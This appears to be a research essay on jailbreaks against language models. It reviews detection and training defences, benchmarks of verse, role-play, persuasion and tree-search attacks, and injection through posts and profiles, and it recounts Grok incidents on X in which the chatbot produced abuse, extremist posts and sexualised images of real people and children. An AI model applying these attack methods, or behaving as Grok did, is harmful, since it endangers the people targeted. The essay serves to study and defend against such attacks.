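The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed its internal state. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one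 alarming word can't dominate the result. This should help with fiction, where alarming words are common.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier tests, attacks got past the team's best probe only about 1.4% of the time. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than a separate classifier did, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. They tended to make different mistakes, which makes one useful as a check on the other. The team chose the weight for each using the same exchanges it used to measure the result, so the benefit of combining them is probably somewhat overstated. The attackers in those exchanges also weren't trying to fool a probe, so the later 1,736-hour test is more informative.

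*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) tested a detector that uses the internal states of a small Llama 3.1 chat model on WildJailbreak's framed and unframed prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the detector scores the harmful prompt higher about 98% of the time. This is encouraging for situational context, because the harm remained detectable despite the framing. But the detector was trained on prompts from the same collection, and Young's results show that performance on familiar prompts can be a poor guide to performance on new ones. Even with a figure of 98%, the detector could also flag too many harmless prompts for a large platform to accept.

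Kadali and Papalexakis used a model's internal activity to block jailbreaks as well as detect them. For each prompt, their method estimates which layers of the model show the strongest signs of a jailbreak, then skips those layers while the model answers. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The remaining 6% would amount to about 60,000 disrupted messages a day on the million-message platform. The researchers used a model with its safety training removed to isolate the effect of the method, so we can't tell from this result how much it would add to a model that already refuses most attacks.

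Detectors that read a model's internal activity can also fail. Hong and colleagues tested GradSafe, which looks for the pattern of parameter changes that a harmful prompt would cause if the model trained on it. Across 20 attacks on five open models, it lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. An attacker who can download the model could also, in principle, search for prompts that produce both a harmful answer and internal activity that the detector would classify as safe. This would be much harder with a commercial chatbot, because users can't inspect the model or the detector.

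### Training the model on attacks

Developers can also train the model to refuse example jailbreaks. How well this works depends on whether the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general or only to recognise those particular jailbreaks.

Li and Liu trained two Qwen models on four of their fluent suffixes, then attacked them with four others produced by a different search. The training gave the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, little protection against the unseen suffixes, which still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Suffixes from a fresh search against the newly trained model succeeded 56.2% of the time. Against the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the unseen suffixes succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and a fresh search found none that worked. The larger model still refused only 1.7% of harmless requests.

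The fresh search is the stronger test because it lets the attacker adapt. The larger model passed it, but only against the same family of attacks and after one training set-up. Li and Liu say this can't establish general robustness. I expect stories to be harder to train against, because there are many more ways to write a story than a short suffix that agrees to help. Training on too many harmful stories could also teach a model to refuse fiction, as seems to have happened with role-play in an early version of Claude.

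### Reasoning about intent and giving safe partial answers

In theory, a model that considers why someone might want an answer could recognise a harmful request even when its framing is new. Hong and colleagues tested a related defence, PrimeGuard, which needs no extra training. It has the model assess a request's intent and risk, then chooses how to handle the request. PrimeGuard reduced the average attack success rate on five open models from 37.9% to 6.9%, the best result among the defences that didn't badly damage ordinary use.

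GPTFuzzer, one of the attacks in that test, is especially relevant to readable prompts because it starts with jailbreaks that people have written, many of them role-play, and repeatedly rewords them. PrimeGuard lowered the attack's success rate by 80.8 percentage points. GPTFuzzer ran its search against the defended model, so it could adapt to some extent, although nobody had redesigned it to defeat PrimeGuard. PrimeGuard also made the models worse at following detailed harmless instructions, lowering their scores by about 10 to 12 points on two tests.

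A model that reasons about intent can only infer a user's purpose from what the user writes, so careful reasoning may lead it to accept a false but plausible explanation. Models that reason before answering also sometimes recognise a request as harmful, then use further reasoning to justify helping with it.

Safe partial answers, such as those OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, reduce the need to guess and make a false alarm less harmful. On the imaginary platform, the 9,990 honest users would lose some technical detail instead of the whole answer, and most novelists would hardly miss that detail. A developer could therefore apply the caution more widely.

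The obvious way to attack such a model is to collect the missing details piece by piece. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 test tried splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, and an attacker could use a partial answer to work out which parts to ask for next. How well this works depends on the task. In a simple model of a long scientific process, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting full details for every step is 36% for a two-step task but only 0.6% for a ten-step task. Withholding details should therefore protect better against making a complicated weapon than against a simple fraud. In both cases, an attacker who can keep rephrasing will do better than these figures suggest.

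## How well do such prompts work on the models of 2025 and 2026?

Readable jailbreaks still work, but how often depends mostly on the model. When researchers rewrote harmful requests as verse in late 2025, DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to about 72% of them and Anthropic's to about 5%. In 2026 tests, some large models gave no more unsafe answers to adversarial prompts than to plain requests, while one Anthropic model resisted persuasion much less well than its predecessor. None of these tests used film plots, and an answer could often count as a successful attack without being useful to a criminal.

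### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how much less safely eight models behave under attack. All eight are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The team chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and sent each one to every model in plain words. They then sent the same requests disguised by jailbreaks from published research and from practitioners. Each disguised request was a single message with no follow-up. They call the loss of safety the resilience gap:

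$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers to plain requests (\%)} - \text{safe answers under attack (\%)}.$$

Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
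| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers was between about 15% and 23% in every category, so the gaps from the plain requests differ mainly because models refuse some kinds of plain request more reliably than others. Violent crime, the subject of many film plots, had the largest gap because the models gave only about 3 unsafe answers to 192 plain requests. Sexual content was the only category in which unsafe answers became rarer under attack, but the drop was small and could easily be chance, given how few plain requests each category had.

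Role-play and template attacks were the most effective group, drawing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text drew unsafe answers only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more than plain requests did. This suggests that describing a situation is still one of the better ways to disguise a request, but the results cover only 11 attacks in seven groups, so each group's average is based on just one or two attacks.

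The group of attacks that Maple and colleagues call "Content Framing & Deception" might have been even more relevant to film plots. They tested one attack from this group but left out the results because their automated evaluator couldn't handle them properly.

The gap also varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. Since the mean for all eight was 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged about zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues don't know why. The models may have recognised and refused the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the evaluator may have misread their answers. If the models refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, this may not help much against a prompt that reads like a question from a film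 fan.

The team kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models in a screening test, and set up each attack in the way that had worked best in trials. Both choices affect the rates, so 18.65% isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary jailbreak works on an ordinary harmful request.

The evaluator's errors add further uncertainty. On a set of answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The false-alarm rate can't be that high across the whole benchmark, because the evaluator would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65% of those under attack. The labelled answers came from just 15 requests and were probably unusually hard to judge, so we don't know the evaluator's error rate on the benchmark itself. If it makes more mistakes on disguised requests than on plain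 ones, the measured gap between them is wrong too.

The benchmark leaves out models that companies offer only through their own services, including most of the best-known chatbots, partly because the terms of service may forbid this kind of testing.

### Requests written as verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons safety benchmark and had a language model rewrite them as verse, with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing harmful. They gave each model the prose and verse versions of every request once. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the prose requests and 43.07% of the verse ones.

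| Provider | Unsafe, prose | Unsafe, verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

Each version got only one attempt, so repetition can't explain the difference. Whether many 2025 models refused a request therefore depended heavily on its form. The much lower rates for OpenAI and Anthropic show that this weakness is not inevitable, although we can't tell from the study what those companies did differently.

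Verse probably disguises a request better than a film plot does, because a poem can express the request through metaphor, while the film-plot prompts contain an open request for help with a real crime. The results for small models fit this explanation, since, as Bisconti and colleagues suggest, these models may fail to recognize the request in a poem. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.14% of the verse requests, but its smallest version did so for only 1.47%. Claude Haiku 4.5, also a small model, did slightly better with verse than with prose.

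A smaller test used 20 poems written by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 0% for the smallest GPT-5 model to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This test is less informative than the larger one because it has so few poems and its results include no prose versions of the same requests.

Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe. All three were among the 25 models tested, so they judged their own answers, and one of them had written the verse. Human raters checked 600 answers and mostly agreed with the judges. But the rules counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions. The gap between verse and prose is too large for this rule to explain fully, but the share of verse requests that produced useful help could be well below 43%.

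One model, GPT-OSS-120B, was tested in both this study and the MLCommons benchmark. Its rate of unsafe answers rose by 8.1 points when requests were written as verse and by 3.3 points under the MLCommons attacks. The two teams used different requests and judges, but both found a fairly small increase.

### Persuasion and search against Anthropic's models

The most detailed recent results for closed models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. A revised version adds Fable 5.1. The study counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rate the answer as harmful.

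He used four types of attack. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrites the request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. In iterative refinement, the model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's refusals. Tree search does the same with several candidate prompts, keeping only the promising ones. The fixed disguises, which include encodings and standard role-play templates, don't adapt to the target.

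| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The fixed disguises hardly ever worked, so reusing a famous role-play prompt from 2023 would probably fail. Rewriting each request individually worked much better.

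The most surprising result is that a single persuasive rewrite succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, persuasion worked almost as often as tree search, with 597 successes compared with 685, although the study says in one sentence that persuasion was the strongest attack on that model. For requests about fraud, white-collar crime and other economic or general crime, the category closest to a heist film, persuasion succeeded 15.7% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.5% on Fable 5.

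Part of that difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. He argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally with every type of attack, while the increase was much larger for persuasion. But persuasion relies on a single rewrite, while tree search can recover from a poor first draft, so the quality of the writing should matter more for persuasion. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but nobody has done it yet. Fable 5.1 seems likely to be more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, but the factor of 18 is not reliable.

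The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4%, and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%), Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That may be right, but declining to reply also prevents a harmful answer. If the model stays silent mainly on the most dangerous prompts, excluding those attempts leaves out some of the most dangerous attacks it resisted. For someone deciding whether to deploy the model, the attack success rate over all attempts is more useful, along with a measure of how often the model fails to answer harmless questions.

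These tests didn't include everything a company might put around its model, such as its own instructions, output filters and monitoring, so the rates could be lower in a finished product.

### What counts as a success?

Judge models can overrate vague answers because compliance is easier to recognise than usefulness. An answer that begins by agreeing, stays on the subject and lists some steps looks like a successful jailbreak, but deciding whether the steps would work takes knowledge of the crime and attention to what is missing. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, tries to correct for this. According to Maple and colleagues, it checks whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer is, so an answer that doesn't refuse but gives little useful information should score low.

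The MLCommons evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 2 for legitimization (treating the harmful act as acceptable) and from 0 to 2 for enablement (helping someone carry it out). In most categories, a 2 on either scale is enough to label the answer unsafe. Suppose a user asks about a heist film and the model cheerfully advises them to recruit a crew, watch the guards and plan an escape. The answer could score 2 for legitimization because it treats robbery as a routine task, even though advice this general deserves at most 1 for enablement. The benchmark would then count the answer as unsafe. That is reasonable for measuring whether safety training failed, but the rating is weak evidence that the answer would help a robber.

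People also find an answer's usefulness harder to judge than its safety. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 answers, their agreement was 0.88 on whether each answer was unsafe but only 0.63 on how useful it was (enablement).

Franco's results show how much the judging rule matters. This table combines tree search and persuasion.

| Judges who must call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
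|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest, a larger difference than between any two models under the same rule. The choice of rule also changes which model looks worst, but Fable 5 looks best under every rule. The share of apparent successes that judges called harmful ranged from 20.0% for the strictest judge to 66.5% for the most lenient.

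An automated attack can make this problem worse because it uses a scoring model to identify answers that look harmful, then searches for more like them. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 20 harmless answers is about 33%. This may help explain why the five-judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8.

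Judges can also miss successful attacks, especially if they read only the beginning of an answer. In a small manual check of persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the user had asked for. One answer began by describing the requested behaviour as emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak, which seems right if the list works as instructions, but books for victims of abuse contain similar lists. Psychological manipulation had the highest success rate of any subject on Fable 5.1, at 45.6%, so disagreements over such answers could noticeably affect the results.

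### Do jailbroken answers lose quality?

Even when a model complies, the jailbreak may make its answer worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary questions and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the same questions with a jailbreak, the tax is

$$\frac{A - A_J}{A}.$$

A model that falls from 60% correct to 40% has therefore paid a tax of one third.

The accuracy of a jailbroken model's answers is hard to measure directly, because few people can safely check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

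Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions about biology. The average drop in performance, or "jailbreak tax", was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which a weaker model may fail to decode. For the other nine, which included role-play, the drop was mostly below 10% for every model except Haiku 4.5. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

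The strongest automated attack in the study reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of the exchanges using this attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model. The attack uses strings found by a search program rather than a story, but it shows that an attacker doesn't always have to accept a worse answer to get past a classifier.

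The low jailbreak tax may not apply to every readable prompt. Zhu and colleagues put each question into a fixed template, or encoded it in a way the model could reverse, so the original question survived. Attacks that use persuasion, verse or tree search rewrite the request itself, which can lose or change important details. Zhu and colleagues report that Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses, over 90%, with attacks in which a language model rephrases the request. Those results came from older models. A newer model might understand a loose rewrite better, but it can't recover a detail that the rewrite left out.

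The jailbreak tax also depends on the task. Averaged over the five models, it was 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts and 21.8% on one that requires difficult reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, it was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training. A jailbroken model may therefore be more reliable for looking up a fact than for planning a complicated crime.

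These results weaken the case for dismissing the film-plot prompts on the grounds that older models gave vague answers. GPT-3.5 may have written generic plans partly because it couldn't write better ones. A current model that treated the request as real could probably give a more detailed answer, but it could also write a better story, and none of these studies measured which would happen. A good test would compare the answer to a film-plot prompt with the film summary and with the model's answer to a harmless question about the film. If the jailbroken answer adds nothing to these that a would-be criminal could use, the jailbreak has little practical value.

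Usefulness matters less when the text itself is harmful. A hateful post or a believable false accusation doesn't have to contain instructions that work, so even a mediocre answer could do damage as soon as someone published it.

### What persistence changes

A prompt with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

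Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because models are much more likely to answer some requests than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance on each attempt, or that one request in 20 always works and the others never do. The table shows how much this matters.

| What lies behind the 5% average | Requests answered after 1 try | Requests answered after 20 tries |
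|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance on each try | 5% | 64% |
| Half the requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 44% |
| One request in 20 always works, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

Franco's results suggest that requests differ a lot in how likely they are to succeed. About half of the tree-search successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps, though this share is approximate because his totals for the steps don't match his main results. If every request had the same small chance at each step, the successes would be spread almost evenly across the steps. Instead, some requests succeeded quickly and most of the others kept failing. Tree search also succeeded on only 8.75% of requests against Fable 5.1, despite many chances to adapt. Three independent attempts, each as effective as the single persuasive rewrite, would have succeeded on about 21%.

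Earlier failures can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. A refusal left in the conversation may make another one more likely, and a company can suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

Attackers can make prompts more effective by revising the ones that fail. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used programs that repeatedly revise a prompt to get a higher danger score from a judge model. The average score for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the programs were searching for high scores, some of this increase may come from answers that scored higher without being more dangerous. Still, a gain this large suggests that testing a small model with a fixed list of prompts can badly underestimate what an adaptive attacker could achieve against it.

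A persistent attacker can also take each request to the model most likely to comply. Requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on Fable 5.1, while requests about white-collar crime succeeded 31.7% of the time on Fable 5.1. The attacker's options include open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or update once they are on the attacker's own computer.

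## What changes when the model answers inside a social platform?

A model is riskier on a social platform than in a private chat in several ways. Its answer can do harm as soon as people see it, even if it would be useless to a criminal. The attacker also doesn't have to put the whole attack in one message, because the model may read posts and profiles before it answers. But the best-known incidents involving Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), came mostly from changed instructions, planted text, and plain requests that the system allowed. No public report so far seems to trace a platform incident to the film-plot method.

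### Where the models sit

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok. X has used Grok since 2024 to let people generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), an article for technology lawyers. Users can mention Grok's account in a thread to get a public reply, or talk to Grok privately.

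Meta has put its Meta AI assistant into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, where people mostly use it in a chat window. A jailbreak there should work much as on any other chatbot, since nobody else sees the answer unless the user shares it. Grok's public replies are a bigger change.

Platforms also use models to moderate posts. A moderation model labels what other people have written, so an attacker tries to get a harmful post labelled as harmless.

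### Other people's text enters the prompt

In a private chat, the prompt normally consists of the company's instructions and the user's messages. When someone asks Grok about a post, the prompt may also include the post, its replies and the author's profile. Any of these could contain an instruction from a stranger, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

The risk grows with the amount of text the model reads. Suppose one post in 10,000 contains a planted instruction and the model reads 50 posts per answer. It would then read at least one planted instruction in about 0.5% of its answers, or about 5,000 times a day on a service that gives a million answers a day. Most of these attempts might fail, but an attacker has to write the post only once and doesn't need to know who will ask about it.

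In August 2026, X users got Grok to publish abuse by putting outrageous statements in their profile descriptions and asking it to repeat them word for word, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*. Grok's replies included a baseless accusation that Musk had committed a sexual crime and a call to assassinate him. A second IBTimes UK article, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, calls the technique "a classic form of indirect injection".

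That label only partly fits. In a typical injection, the planted text contains an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. Here the planted text was the abuse itself, and the user, who had often written the profile too, openly asked the model to repeat it. Attackers put the abuse in the profile so that the message would look harmless.

This resembles a human-readable adversarial prompt in that a filter checking only the user's message would find nothing wrong. A check on Grok's finished reply would have worked much better, because the reply was abusive whatever caused it.

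### The answer is public

People who want instructions for a crime have a good reason to ask in private, because in a thread on X anyone could see the request and the account that made it. The film-plot prompts ask for a plan for a real crime, so they seem better suited to a private chat than to Grok's public replies.

Public replies are more attractive than private ones to someone who wants others to see an insult, a false accusation or a sexualised picture. Any of these can hurt its target even if it is badly made.

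Some readers may also take a false claim from Grok more seriously than the same claim from an anonymous user, because Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximum truth-seeking" system. In the August incident, readers of the thread could see that a user had asked Grok to repeat a profile, but a screenshot could leave out that request. X removed many of the posts, but IBTimes UK reported that screenshots of them were still circulating.

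Outsiders can measure the problem when a model's images are published, whereas only the company could count images made in private chats. Fox News reported that the monitoring firm Copyleaks reviewed Grok's public photo feed around the start of 2026 and found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image of a real person per minute, or about 1,440 a day. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. At Copyleaks' rate, producing that many images would take 16 days even if every one showed a child. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of image, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Copyleaks was right to call its rate conservative.

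### Successful prompts spread

When a prompt works in a public thread, every reader can see what to type. Copyleaks saw misuse of Grok's image tool shift quickly from self-promotion to large-scale harassment. Musk drew more attention to the misuse. According to *Grok stories*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Bode on the technology blog Techdirt, he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture it had already altered to add a bikini, then replied "perfect" to the result.

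People also share jailbreaks outside the platforms they target. Hussain and Vincent repeat a widely cited figure from Shen and colleagues, who identified 131 "jailbreak communities" by comparing the wording of 1,405 jailbreaks. These communities are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people, and contain about 11 prompts each on average. The figure therefore reflects how much people copy and adapt one another's prompts. Hussain and Vincent list storytelling and invented settings among the recurring strategies, so situational context is part of what people share.

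When a prompt is spreading, how quickly the platform blocks it can matter more than how often the prompt works. Suppose one person starts using a prompt and the number of users doubles every hour. After six hours, 64 people would be using it, and after 12 hours, 4,096 would. In May 2026, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, got X to commit to reviewing reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. This could be reasonable for individual posts, but it would be too slow to stop a prompt spreading this fast.

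Sharing prompts helps defenders too, since a popular prompt is easy to find and then block or use in training. When Hussain and Vincent tested ChatGPT in 2026, it often refused prompts containing well-known jailbreak phrases. Story-based prompts should be harder to counter this way, because a thousand users could each pick a different film and write the request in their own words. Blocking one version would do little to stop the others.

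### Minors use the same service

In a private chat, a company can adapt the answer to the age on the account. On a social platform, a crime novelist and a 13-year-old who didn't ask the question may both read the same public reply, so the company has to make it suitable for the youngest people likely to see it or hide it from some accounts.

Hiding content doesn't always work. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's page on its case against the company that provides X, reports that accounts not verified as adult could still access some age-gated pornography, though only under specific conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X changed its system after Ofcom raised it.

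Users also altered photographs of children. Vergnolle found that X's risk reports took a narrow approach to protecting minors, focusing on age checks and control of access to the platform. Age checks can block children's access to adult images, but they can't stop an adult from making a sexualised image of a child. In one report, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed the risk of its dissemination as low.

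Companion chatbots raise a different problem because the company itself provides the role-play. Grok's companions, such as Ani, are characters that users talk to, so a user doesn't have to invent a fictional setting, and the model may have to break character to refuse. xAI has restricted the companions from having sexually explicit conversations with users in the UK, according to Ofcom.

### When the model is the moderator

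Readable text and situational context could also help an attacker fool a moderation model, though this isn't a jailbreak as defined here because the attacker isn't asking the model for an answer. For example, a person could present a real threat as a line from a screenplay and hope that the model labels it as fiction. If the moderator is a language model that writes out its verdict, the post could also include an instruction to give a particular verdict. A classifier that produces only scores can't follow such an instruction, but the wording of a post can still affect the scores.

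A mistake by a moderation model can affect many more people than a jailbreak in a private chat. If a platform wrongly passes 100 harmful posts in a day and each gets 5,000 views, those posts get 500,000 views in total. A hundred successful jailbreaks in private chats would initially reach only the hundred people who wrote them. The writer of a post also gets useful feedback by seeing whether the post stays up.

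It's not clear how often anyone has done this to a large platform. In laboratory tests, safety classifiers have missed many harmful requests in unfamiliar framings, so posts could plausibly get past moderation models in the same way. None of the platform incidents discussed here involved such an attack, though. Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal hate and terrorist content, but its October 2026 update doesn't attribute the problem to deceptive wording.

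Automated systems can also make the opposite mistake without an attack. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Meta wrongly took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on 17 October. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume. The traffic looked like a bot's, and automated protections restricted the account. Some users suspected political censorship. Because these systems reacted to behaviour rather than to the meaning of a post, the case is weak evidence about whether someone could fool a language model. It does illustrate the harm false alarms can do, especially when the account is political and the mistake comes just before an event.

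### What caused the known incidents?

Grok's failures had several causes, though people often describe them as jailbreaks or manipulation. In 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up a debunked theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to users who had asked unrelated questions and had not attacked the model. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, the company's own instructions to the model.

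The antisemitic posts of July 2025, in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", also followed a change to the operator's instructions. Users probably provoked some of those posts, and Musk has blamed some of Grok's controversial answers on "adversarial prompting". The new instructions and the provocations could both have contributed, because a provocation that failed under the old instructions can succeed under new ones. If so, restoring the old instructions would help more than blocking individual prompts.

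The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026 came largely from plain requests. Vergnolle writes that a picture and a few words were enough. Fox News cites several cases documented by Reuters in which Grok fully complied when users asked it to digitally undress real women.

Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images of people even after some users told it that those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This is strong evidence against calling the images a jailbreak problem, because a jailbreak normally hides or excuses a harmful purpose, and these users openly stated the most important objection to their request.

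xAI's terms do forbid undressing real people, so these images broke the company's written rules. But a rule in the terms of service doesn't make a model refuse. If neither the training nor a filter enforces the rule, a user has nothing to get past.

Legal documents can leave it unclear whether a user wrote an elaborate jailbreak or made an ordinary request. In July 2026, xAI sued a user who had allegedly "manipulated" Grok into creating sexual images of other people, including children. "Manipulated" could mean either. In a separate lawsuit against xAI, a woman alleges that her stepfather chose Grok to make sexual images of her as a child because it was less restrictive than other models, which would suggest that he didn't need a clever prompt.

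IBTimes UK mentions the incident most similar to situational context, in which users got Grok to give extreme answers to hypothetical scenarios, including some where it prioritized saving Musk over large numbers of other people. The answers were embarrassing rather than dangerous. Although a described situation drew them out, the scenario was the question itself, not a cover for a request that Grok should have refused.

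Chatbots can give bad answers without an attack or a harmful request, and better resistance to jailbreaks would not prevent this. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims.

| Incident | Main cause | Readable jailbreak? |
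|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies, 2025 | Unauthorised change to the operator's instructions | No |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Changed operator instructions, probably with some provocation | Mostly no |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026 | Plain requests that the system allowed | Mostly no |
| Abuse repeated from profiles, August 2026 | Planted text and a request to repeat it | Partly, but closer to injection |
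| Extreme answers about saving Musk | Hypothetical scenarios | Closest case, with little danger |
| No Kings account offline, October 2026 | Automated reaction to unusual traffic | No |

The table probably misses readable jailbreaks that worked. An abusive public post gets noticed, but someone who gets a robbery plan in a private chat has no reason to report it. The known incidents are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong in public than of how often people use stories to jailbreak a platform's chatbot.

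Grok's explanations aren't good evidence of the causes either. When users asked what had happened in the August incident, it called it a "prompt-injection glitch", but IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI. In January, it wrote a public apology for an image of two young girls only after a user asked for one. A chatbot generates such explanations the same way it generates any other answer, and Grok may have repeated what people on X were saying.

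### What the companies did

In January 2026, Grok began limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images and probably made users easier to identify, but it didn't by itself change what a subscriber could request. Fox News based its report of the limit on a reply from the chatbot.

xAI also changed the standalone Grok service, which operates outside X. Ofcom reports that around the time it opened its investigation, the company blocked people from using the service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with the service's image tool. The later restriction depends on location, so it doesn't tell us what the tool will do elsewhere.

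Other measures target users after they have broken the rules. In its July lawsuit, xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts during 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects reports of child abuse material. It said these actions had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about 375 reports a day and one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports may concern one person and investigations take time.

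These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how useful the reports were. In the lawsuit about the stepfather, the plaintiff alleges that xAI's report included the original photograph but none of the thousands of generated images. She also alleges that the company didn't respond when investigators asked for the images and information that would have helped identify him.

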